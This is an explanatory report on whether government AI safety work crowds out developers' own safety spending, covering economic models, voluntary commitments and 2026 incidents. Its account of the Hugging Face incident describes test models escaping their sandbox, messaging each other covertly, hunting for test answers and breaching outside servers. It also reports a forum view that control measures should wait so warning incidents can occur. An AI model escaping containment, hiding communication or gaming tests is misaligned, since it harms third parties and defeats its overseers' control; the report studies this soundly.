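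The result applies to computing that a developer can use however it likes. A government could instead offer cheap computing only to developers that commit to a certain level of safety. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying this option in later work. Such a condition would be hard to enforce if the developer could meet it with safety work it already planned and move its own computing to performance.

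A modest subsidy to only one developer may also strengthen it enough that its rivals cut back on safety work. Jensen and colleagues found that a very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. This result assumes that the prize for winning has a fixed value. If a more capable model is worth more even without competitors, the winner still has a reason to keep spending on performance.

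The model gives only limited support for subsidising the more careful developer. Doing so helps if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster and the rival greatly underestimates how difficult safety is. When the difference between the developers is modest, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely. If the careful developer is careful because it expects more harm from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, which then feels less pressure to race, while the careful one is less willing to sacrifice safety to catch up.

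The model was too complex for Jensen and colleagues to prove most of these results, so they solved it by computer for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tested. The condition for identical developers has the clearest explanation. The advice on whom to subsidise is more fragile because it changes with assumptions about who can cause a disaster and what makes a developer careful.

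### Racing faster after safety improves

A developer can also offset safety gains by speeding up its research, without cutting its safety budget. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers that each choose what share of their computing to use for making models more capable. Each devotes a fixed 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future earnings of all three. If none occurs, one wins a commercial prize, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win.

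In the main scenario, the developers spend half their computing on capability research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised their joint profit would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose to spend half their computing on research.

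In this model, the White House Accord's voluntary audits and controls don't slow the race. A racing developer would accept a month's delay only if it reduced the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, and the rest arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. Audits of safety work change neither of these incentives, so each developer still gains as much from going faster.

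Audits could still reduce risk by making developers do more safety work, but part of the gain would be lost. Gan tested a rule that raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%. The developers responded by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could under the rule. Risk still fell, from 75% to about 54%.

A second test in the same paper, which makes each unit of safety research 25% more productive, is closer to what public alignment research might do. If developers kept to their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they speed up, with a research share of 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

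The offset rate does not measure this as crowding out, because the developers' safety share is fixed and they cannot cut it when someone else does more. The model therefore can't show whether they would want to. Letting them choose their share would not solve the problem, because the model leaves customer revenue out of their objective, so they would move the computing that serves customers into safety work. The model does show that a quarter or more of a safety improvement can be lost even when the offset rate is zero.

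### Work that is easy to measure

A rule can also shift effort within one company. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. A bonus for measurable results draws their attention away from their other tasks. A teacher paid by pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When tasks compete for the same attention, a fixed salary can work better than a bonus.

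A government can count the evaluations a developer runs, but it has much more difficulty checking whether a team is making progress on understanding why models deceive people. A law that requires evaluations, or a programme that pays for them, could therefore pull staff away from alignment research.

If a developer employs 40 people on evaluations and 60 on alignment research, and a law then requires work that takes 70 evaluators, the effect on alignment research depends on how easily the developer can hire. The table assumes that the developer's benefit from each kind of work is proportional to the logarithm of the number of people doing it, with weights of 40 for evaluations and 60 for alignment research.

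| Hiring | Evaluation staff under the law | Alignment staff under the law |
|---|---|---|
| No new staff available | 70 | 30 |
| Each new hire costs more than the last* | 70 | 50 |
| Unlimited staff at constant pay | 70 | 60 |

*Total staff costs rise with the square of the number employed.

In the middle case, the law adds 30 evaluators, but the loss of 10 alignment researchers offsets a third of that gain. Total safety staff still rise from 100 to 120, so the law looks successful. A payment for each evaluation would have the same effect if it raised evaluation staff to 70. The size of the loss depends on whether the same people can do both jobs and on the shortage of alignment researchers discussed earlier.

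The loss would be smaller if evaluations made alignment research more useful, for example by revealing faults that only new training methods could fix. An evaluation that only produces a document for the regulator would not reduce the loss. In the middle case, the developer would keep all 60 alignment researchers if the evaluations raised the weight it placed on their work by 30%.

Holmström and Milgrom also argued that employers can reduce the problem by giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A developer could hire outside testers for the required evaluations without reassigning its alignment team. Similarly, if a government institute ran some of the evaluations, a developer might cut its own testing and move the staff to alignment research. This would displace private testing but increase alignment research, which a mandate might reduce.

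### Which predictions hold across the models

In both Laufer and colleagues' model and Tsoy's, a safety standard for the finished product raises safety if it is stricter than what companies already achieve, but not if it is looser. Both models assume that the government enforces the standard and that companies don't respond by abandoning the product. Tsoy warns that a very strict rule could lead downstream companies to stop using AI, or the developer to leave the market.

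Standards for both the developer and the downstream company are also safer than a standard for one. They prevent the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues found, because the developer can't leave its share of the work to the downstream company. In Tsoy's model, a strict standard for the downstream product prevents companies from cancelling out the effect of an audit of the developer. Multitasking supports the same approach, since a company is most likely to neglect whatever a rule leaves out. But it also limits what more rules can do, because some important work can't be measured well enough to require.

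In the racing models, safety effort and safety can move in different directions. Cheaper computing can lead a developer to spend more on safety and still cause more risk, and better safety research can encourage faster development. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Gan reliably estimates the size of this effect, but it appears under different assumptions. Laufer and colleagues also found that developers shifted effort to performance when others had to handle safety.

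A rule on developers displaces safety work by downstream companies in some economic models but not in others. The difference matters because the EU's and California's duties for the most capable AI models fall on developers. Company records could help distinguish the two cases. If downstream companies aim for a fixed level of safety, they should spend less on filters and testing after moving to a safer model. If they instead add a fixed amount of safety, their spending should stay the same, and finished products would gain the full safety improvement from the rules on developers.

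## Incidents, perceived risk and the pressure to spend

A public programme can lead a developer to cut its safety spending even if the developer doesn't know the programme exists. If public work makes AI models go wrong less often, fewer customers complain, fewer victims sue and lawmakers lose interest, so the developer has less reason to spend. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, makes this argument about charity-funded safety work. Its author thinks the argument has mattered far more since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

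### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, could exploit software weaknesses. The models should have had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out through a service for installing software, used the same service to leave one another messages, and searched other companies' computers for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers from 11 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

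OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July engineers rebuilt the overloaded service and wiped the message board, though the people leading that response did not know the board existed.

The public breach had a much larger effect. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, other states asked it to preserve documents, and OpenAI moved staff and computing power into safety. But the breach was not the only cause. In August OpenAI's representatives said the new measures were not a direct response to it and were partly prompted by the hacking abilities of the company's forthcoming Astra model (Сизов, *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*, 2026). Six days later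 OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra as reasons.

### From incidents to spending and back

The post describes two processes. In the first, a developer pays for safety work until another dollar spent on it brings no more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on making models more capable. If a charity pays for work the developer would have paid for anyway, the result is ordinary crowding out.

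The second process concerns how dangerous AI looks. Warning signs make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, so developers put more effort into safety, either by choice or because new laws require it. The extra effort leads to fewer warning signs, people worry less, and effort falls again. The author compares this to a thermostat. Someone who lights a fire in a room with a thermostat saves on heating, but the room ends up no warmer.

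Ordinary crowding out requires the developer to know what the government is doing. In the thermostat argument, the developer only has to notice that it has fewer incidents, lawsuits and angry customers, so it could cut its safety spending without following what the government does.

Public safety work could reduce the pressure on a developer to spend even if it doesn't resemble the developer's own work. For example, a programme that taught hospitals to catch a chatbot's mistakes could reduce the pressure on the company that made the chatbot. Any cut in the company's safety spending would come only after incidents had become rarer, so a study that compared spending just before and just after the programme began could miss it.

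### How much the thermostat cancels

Suppose developers spend £30m a year on safety, four visible incidents happen each year, and doubling total effort would halve the number of incidents. A government then adds £10m of safety work that developers know nothing about. The result depends on how strongly their spending responds to the number of incidents.

| Response to a small fall in incidents | Developers' spending | Total effort | Incidents a year | Offset rate |
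|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £30.0m | £40.0m | 3.0 | 0 |
| Spending falls 0.5% for each 1% fall | £27.0m | £37.0m | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Spending falls 1% for each 1% fall | £25.4m | £35.4m | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Spending falls 3% for each 1% fall | £22.9m | £32.9m | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Developers cut until there are four incidents again | £20.0m | £30.0m | 4.0 | 1 |

If a 1% fall in incidents reduces spending by m%, the offset on the first pound of public money is m/(1 + m). The author suggests that outside work which reduces warning signs may be "mostly useless", but this requires developers to behave roughly as in the last row, where they tolerate a fixed number of incidents. If they relax only somewhat as incidents become rarer, part of the public contribution remains. There appears to be no estimate of m.

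The evidence that spending returns to a stable level is weak. The author admits that the process can be slow and uneven, and that governments may do too much or too little. The appropriate level of effort also keeps rising as models become more capable. On this view, the Hugging Face incident happened because OpenAI's effort had fallen behind.

Four months after the incident, OpenAI reported that it monitored its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company had not visibly relaxed its monitoring by November, but it could still cut back later because monitoring has a running cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at 20% during development.

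Some of Anthropic's behaviour fits the commercial account. Its share prospectus warned investors that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The prospectus also warned of lawsuits over harm caused by the company's models, although an expert told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But if Anthropic is right that no particular incident prompted its later training delay, its safety effort doesn't depend only on recent incidents.

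### What drivers did when cars became safer

Economists have studied a similar response on the roads. In the 1960s the US government made carmakers fit safety features such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. Drivers who feel safer may drive less carefully, which economists call risk compensation or the Peltzman effect. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) found evidence broadly consistent with more risk-taking after the rules came in. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths overall, because more people outside the cars were dying.

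Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to research in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the benefit of the devices seemed far larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* reports that most tests of car safety policies have found some offset, but that they used aggregate data, which cannot show how individual drivers behaved.

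Racing drivers seem to respond more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. A racing driver can win by going slightly faster, while a commuter who speeds saves only a few minutes. Developers competing for the lead are more like racing drivers in this respect. But a racing driver risks his own life, and much of the harm from an AI model falls on strangers. A developer that was never cautious for the sake of strangers cannot become less so when the danger to them falls.

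### Taking more risk without spending less

The road studies measured how people used safer cars, not what carmakers spent on safety. The closest equivalent in AI is in Gan's model, where developers race faster when safety research improves. The economist Philip Trammell distinguishes this response from crowding out in *Notes on risk compensation*. In his simplest model, the developer chooses only how capable a system to deploy. It does no safety work, so outsiders cannot displace any.

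Write S for the safety work that others do and A for the capability the developer chooses. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and a world without the system is worth w. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−A/S), which falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. The developer therefore maximises

e^(−A/S) × (A + w),

and its best choice is A = S − w, or zero if S is smaller than w. The table takes w as 2 and assumes that capability beyond 6 is worth nothing more to the developer.

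| Safety work by others (S) | Capability deployed (A) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 61% |
| 8 | 6 | 47% |
| 16 | 6 | 69% |
| 32 | 6 | 83% |

At first, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely, because the developer deploys a system that it would otherwise have held back. Once the developer has all the capability it wants, further safety work reduces the danger. Trammell uses aeroplanes as an example. If they crashed as often as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. After planes became safe enough for wide use, further work made each flight much safer.

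The first half of the table applies only if developers are holding back. One reader of Trammell's notes doubted that they were. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint yet but thought this could well change. It had changed somewhat by August 2026, when OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. A public institute that supplied such evidence sooner could shorten a pause like that, even if OpenAI's safety budget stayed the same.

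### Quiet fixes and published findings

The forum post's argument also applies to government institutes, though the post does not discuss them. Suppose AISI finds that an unreleased model will help users break into home routers. It tells the developer privately, and the developer fixes the fault. The developer's managers know about the fault, but customers, courts and lawmakers don't, so they put less pressure on the developer than if the fault had reached users.

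Publishing the finding after the fix could restore much of that pressure without any victims. If four incidents would have happened and the institute quietly prevents two, developers feel only the pressure from the other two. If it publishes both findings, and each has half the effect of an incident, the pressure is equivalent to three incidents. If a published finding worried people as much as an incident, the pressure would be the same as from four incidents, and the harm would still halve.

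A published finding probably puts less pressure on a company to spend on safety than an incident does, since it has no victims to sue and is unlikely to lead to a subpoena. But OpenAI's experience suggests that private warnings can have even less effect. Its own staff had seen the agents communicating in May, and the tests continued. OpenAI acted quickly on many of the faults the institutes reported privately, however, so warnings from outsiders may have more effect than those from colleagues.

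Publishing test results can also reduce the pressure to spend on safety. A report that a model passed every test reassures customers and lawmakers even if the tests missed something. Trammell sees evaluations as a way to avoid risk compensation when they show a developer that it has underestimated the danger. An evaluation that made a developer overconfident would have the opposite effect. An institute that published every embarrassing finding might also lose its voluntary access to models.

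### Counting on small incidents

The post's author would like to see more warning signs, such as an incident in which AI systems copy themselves out of a company and hack into data centres before people contain them. An incident like that could lead governments to agree on a treaty, so safety work that prevents it could be slightly harmful as well as useless.

That conclusion depends on the incidents staying small. Suppose an incident does 10 units of harm and frightens developers into work that cuts the chance of a disaster costing 1,000 units from 3% to 1.5%. That work saves an expected 15 units, so the incident does more good than harm. But if there is a 1-in-200 chance that the incident itself grows into the disaster, its expected cost rises by 5 units to 15, which cancels the gain. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to know whether such an incident would do more good than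 harm.

Nobody chose how large the Hugging Face incident would be. Axios reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the version it used by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring is a form of AI control, which means restricting and watching models that might act against their developers' wishes. The author suggests that companies should not adopt control methods yet, so that warning signs can appear. Following that advice here would have left Hugging Face to suffer the harm that warned everyone else.

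The author limits the advice to a first phase, in which AI systems could not take over the world even without control measures. In a second phase they could take over without such measures, and good control becomes very important. In a third phase control no longer works, and safety depends on the systems' own aims. The author concedes that people may be very unsure whether AI systems could take over, which makes it hard to know when to stop waiting. Even in this account, preventing small incidents is only "a bit harmful", because small early incidents might have prompted developers to prevent the larger ones anyway.

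Prevention also has benefits that the thermostat model leaves out. It spares the victims of each incident it stops. Developers take time to reduce their safety efforts, so the risk is lower in the meantime, and a few safer years could matter a great deal if governments used them to write better rules. A published method for detecting deception remains available after attention fades, and it makes later private safety spending more effective. Even if developers cut spending until the number of incidents returned to its old level, they could still respond to the next scare more cheaply.

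### Work that escapes the effect

The author thinks the argument hardly applies to work that reduces long-term danger without making current models look safer, such as ambitious alignment research that may be useful only for much more capable models, or methods of checking whether countries are obeying an AI treaty. An earlier post on the same forum, *When is AI safety research harmful*, similarly distinguishes highly theoretical research, which might not happen without outside funding, from practical research, which companies would do more of anyway. The 2026 post also recommends political advocacy, which could turn an incident into law. Technology companies would probably respond by lobbying more, but that would at least cost them money.

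The author thinks safety jobs at AI companies can be useful. People who care about catastrophic risk may do the work better than a company's commercial interests require, and may stop the company from hiding problems instead of fixing them. Some companies may also spend more on safety than commercial pressure demands. Savings would be a benefit if a developer used them well, but the author expects most of the money to go into racing faster.

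Among public programmes, the Alignment Project's more theoretical grants are therefore largely outside the effect. Its grants for work on current models are more exposed, as are AISI's tests of safeguards when the findings are shared only with the company.

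## What developers have done since 2023

In the three years since the first government safety institutes opened in November 2023, developers dropped or weakened several safety commitments and then, after July 2026, moved staff and computing power into safety. They have published very few figures, so most of the evidence consists of promises, pauses and staff moves.

### Promises made and dropped, 2023 to early 2026

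Two developers made safety commitments just before governments set up the institutes. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, according to its *Transparency Hub*. The policy called for stronger safeguards for more capable models.

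OpenAI's pledge covered a fixed amount of computing power, not a share of whatever it bought later. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that OpenAI's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining work into other groups. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Government work is unlikely to have caused the team's closure. The British institute was then six months old and mainly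 tested existing models, so it was no substitute for research on systems that nobody had built.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for safety checks that had once taken months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models ahead of rivals, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. That month, OpenAI also revised its safety policy to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

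Of all the cuts, the shorter testing looks most like crowding out, because the British and American institutes had begun testing OpenAI's models before release. But outside testers also got less time, and a company that was leaving its testing to others would have reason to give them more. If automated tests did the same work faster, OpenAI's safety effort also fell less than its testing time did.

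Anthropic made the most visible retreat in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a promise to stop training a model whose capabilities had outpaced the company's safety measures. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. These executives thought governments were doing too little, whereas crowding out would mean that companies did less because governments were doing a lot.

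Breaking a safety promise doesn't necessarily mean cutting safety spending. Anthropic now publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it delayed a training run although no commitment required it to. Counting commitments would also exaggerate effort, since by Anthropic's own account the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks it has joined overlap considerably.

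### After July 2026

Between 21 July and 18 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* shows that the companies disclosed these incidents unevenly. Google's three break-ins happened in May, and the company disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

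OpenAI reacted first, disclosing in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. It also said it would not pass the cost of its new monitoring system on to customers. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

At that point Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Less than a month later, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

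Anthropic announced a training delay on 30 November that may last beyond January if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety, WPXI reported. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News. Anthropic had already moved dozens of staff to safety work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and planned to move a further group of more than 100, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

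Some of this work has a high private return. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which protect its trade secrets as well as the public.

OpenAI also lost safety staff in the autumn. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest, and the company dismissed three safety researchers, as Mowshowitz recounted. Robinson said he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He also thought alignment lacked scientific understanding, not resources. If he is right, a rise in spending could overstate the rise in safety.

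### What the published figures measure

The few published quantities have different bases, so comparing them directly is a mistake.

| Quantity | Value | What the value refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment pledge | 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023 |
| OpenAI's new monitoring | About 20% | Extra computing cost of the work it covers |
| Anthropic's safety research | About 6% | Computing power used for AI research and development, 13–20 July 2026 |
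| Anthropic's safety research run by AI agents | About 12% | Computing power used for research that AI agents ran |
| Anthropic's staff moves | Dozens, then more than 100 | Technical staff moved to safety and security, with no total given |

The 6% figure is the closest thing to a measurement of a developer's safety effort. It comes from Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and covers work such as alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training large models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones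 para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share of staff time could therefore be much higher than 6%. This may explain why Amodei wrote, five days before the post, that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks.

The share of research computing that a company uses for safety can change even if the amount of safety work stays the same. Suppose a company uses 6 of its 100 units for safety. Starting a training run that takes 50 more units would lower the share to 4%, while postponing training that would have used 20 of the original 100 units would raise it to 7.5%. Anthropic's delay of its next model will therefore probably raise its safety share even before the reassigned staff have done anything.

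Anthropic has not said how much it spends on computing for research, so the 6% can be converted into money only by assumption. The company spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's estimate, but this includes the cost of serving customers. If half went to research and the July share held all quarter, safety research used about $300m of computing in three months. If only a tenth went to research, it used $60m, or $240m a year, which is still roughly three times the British institute's annual budget of £60m. These figures exclude salaries.

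OpenAI has published figures on how its use of computing power changed after a safety restriction. On 7 August it moved its Astra model into higher-security environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%, so the restriction mostly moved computing power between models. Some of the work on the other models may have been safety work, but the figures don't separate it from capability work.

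Google and Meta appear to have published nothing comparable. Anthropic plans to repeat its measurements regularly. Its first sample covers a week that ended on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack and three days before Anthropic halted its own cyber evaluations. The sample therefore comes close to measuring Anthropic's effort before the summer's incidents became public.

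### Which causes fit the record

No public source appears to attribute any of these cuts to government safety work. Companies would have little reason to admit such a motive, but most of the cuts have another well-documented explanation.

Competition is the best explanation for the retreats of 2024 to early 2026. Leike complained about products, the Financial Times' sources about release dates, and Anthropic's executive about rivals. But competition does not explain the increases after July, because Google and Meta were releasing stronger models at the same time. Competition for staff may have contributed a little to the increases, if Amodei is right that companies copy one another's responsible practices to attract recruits.

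Incidents explain much of the increase in August and September, including the monitoring OpenAI introduced. Amodei attributed his September change of mind to the Hugging Face attack and the growing ability of AI to speed up its own development, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. The second reason doesn't depend on incidents, because a developer whose models are becoming more capable has more to guard against even if nothing has gone wrong. Incidents also don't explain the November delay, if Anthropic's account of it is right.

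The evidence on investors is mixed. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and the price rose. Managers could not have predicted the rise, and before the announcement the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.3 trillion. Amodei described earlier launch delays as costly. A company trying to please shareholders in the short run would more likely have kept to its schedule, but managers who expected a large liability from an accident might have made the same choice as managers who cared about the public. The effect of legal pressure on OpenAI is even harder to separate from the effect of the incidents, because the state investigations followed the breach.

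Government work did raise private effort in at least one case. When Anthropic set out its new security measures on 31 August, it began with the break-ins it had found in its own records and the unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 took during British government testing. The British testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so some of Anthropic's effort went into preventing a repeat of an accident that the test itself had caused.

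### Why comparing before and after fails

Comparing developers' safety spending before and after a public programme starts is not a valid test for crowding out, because incidents increase both public and private spending. In the autumn of 2026 the British government promised its institute more money, and in the same months developers moved staff into safety. Anyone who looked only at the timing would conclude that public money attracts private effort, even if incidents had caused both increases.

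Write I for the rise in private spending that an incident would have caused without any public programme. If the programme costs G and its true offset rate is c, private spending changes by I − cG. A before-and-after comparison mistakes this whole change for a response to the programme, so it gives an apparent offset rate of

c − I/G.

Suppose an incident would, on its own, lead developers to spend £150m more on safety, but it also leads the government to start a £100m programme that displaces £60m of private money. Developers' spending then rises by £90m, so the apparent offset rate is −0.9, which looks like strong crowding in, even though the true rate is 0.6.

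More years of data don't help if every scare has the same effect. If each one raises what developers would spend by 1.5 times as much as it raises public spending, the apparent crowding-out rate stays at −0.9 however many scares the data cover.

Competition can cause the opposite error, making crowding out look larger than it is. A government worried about a race between developers may expand its testing just as the race leads developers to cut theirs. If the race removes £20m of private testing while the government adds £50m, the apparent offset rate is 0.4 even if the programme displaced nothing. The shorter testing periods of 2025 could be an example.

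Displacement would also be small compared with the companies' growth. The British institute's budget of £60m is about $80m, or 0.2% of the nearly $40bn a year that Anthropic was spending on computing by the third quarter of 2026. A developer of that size could cut its safety work by £60m with little visible change in its total spending.

### Comparisons that could work

A valid comparison requires an estimate of what the developer would have done without the public programme. A second developer could provide one. Suppose two companies each spend £100m on testing, and a government institute then spends £40m on tests of the first company's models only. A year later, the first company spends £130m and the second £150m. If both would otherwise have grown at the same pace, the institute displaced £20m of the first company's spending, an offset rate of 0.5. Looking at the first company alone would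 give −0.75, because its spending rose by £30m.

The two companies would have to be alike in every other way that matters, which is hard to arrange when the institutes test only with a developer's consent. A company may agree because it is already expanding its safety team, which makes the offset look too small, or because it hopes to save money, which makes the offset look too large. The company that the institute doesn't test may also adopt the institute's published methods and save money on its own tests, in which case its spending no longer shows what would have happened without the institute.

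Comparing risk areas within one company avoids many of these problems, because a change in the company's revenue or leadership affects all of its safety work. For example, an institute might test whether models help with biological weapons but not whether they harm users' mental health. If the company's spending on biological tests then grew more slowly than its spending on mental health tests, this would suggest displacement, provided the two had grown at similar rates before.

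This comparison overstates crowding out if the developer moves money from the area the institute tests to the other. Suppose the developer spends £50m on each area and would have raised both to £70m without the institute. The institute spends £40m on tests in the first area, so the developer moves £10m to the second and ends up spending £60m and £80m. Dividing the £20m gap by the institute's £40m gives an offset rate of 0.5. But the institute displaced only £10m in the first area, a rate of 0.25, and did not reduce the developer's total safety effort.

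The incidents of 2026 would also distort this comparison. All of them involved hacking, so developers had a special reason to spend more in an area the institutes already tested heavily. A researcher would do better to compare two areas without dramatic incidents, or to use the years before 2026.

A government could remove most of these distortions by choosing at random. For example, an institute could list the risk areas it plans to cover for each developer, draw lots to decide which to start with, and tell the developers the order in advance. The areas covered first would then differ from the others only by chance. The main weakness is that five developers and six risk areas give only 30 combinations, so the comparison could probably detect a large offset but not a small one. An institute might also object to leaving a serious risk until last, but it could draw lots only among areas of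 similar urgency.

The interruptions to outside testing in 2026 would provide evidence about crowding out, even though they were not random, if developers' spending on each risk in the surrounding months were public.

### Logging computing power by purpose

Two proposals made for other reasons could supply much of the missing information. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips so that outsiders can check whether it has slowed its work on capabilities. The log would record each job's owner, time, chip type, code and data. The company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would then check the totals.

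Their example of a company that has not slowed down uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 19% to serve customers, 4% for filters that catch misuse, 4% for research that does little for capabilities, and 2% to serve customers whose data it then trains on. The other 7% goes unused because some chips are always idle. Research that does little for capabilities is therefore about 6% of all research computing, close to Anthropic's own figure.

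The definitions of capability work differ, however. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic counted work that helped both equally as capability work, so it presumably counted projects that were mostly about safety as safety work. A company could therefore report a lower safety share under Dean and Larsen's definition without changing its work.

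Accuracy is a bigger problem, because a company might run capability work on chips outside the log or label it as something else. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to withstand deliberate cheating, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, the method could still detect a slowdown in which capability research falls from 64% to 20%. The error would be too large for measuring displacement, because non-capability research gets only 4% of computing power in their example.

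Constant errors in a company's reported safety work would do less harm than errors that change over time, because a study of displacement needs changes more than exact levels. If a company always overstates its safety work by a quarter, a 10% fall still appears as a 10% fall. The comparison becomes misleading if the company begins to exaggerate when the public programme starts, perhaps to reassure the institute that it is still doing its share.

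To help detect crowding out, the logs would also need to divide safety work by type and risk. A total for all non-capability research cannot show whether a developer cut its biological tests after a government started its own. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 non-capability projects, sampled by the company at random in proportion to their computing power. That would help outsiders judge whether projects are labeled correctly, but 30 projects would give only a rough idea of how much computing power went to each risk.

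Computing power is only part of safety effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and outside bodies also track how developers divide research spending and researchers' time, to find out how far AI is automating AI research and whether that speeds up capabilities more than safety. The same records would show whether a developer had replaced safety staff with AI agents, which would look like a cut in safety effort if measured by staff and an increase if measured by chips.

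Companies have reason to resist publishing a detailed log, since it would show competitors what they were working on. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check the data without publishing it, and the company has said such evaluators will monitor measurements like its safety share. But Mowshowitz complains that companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

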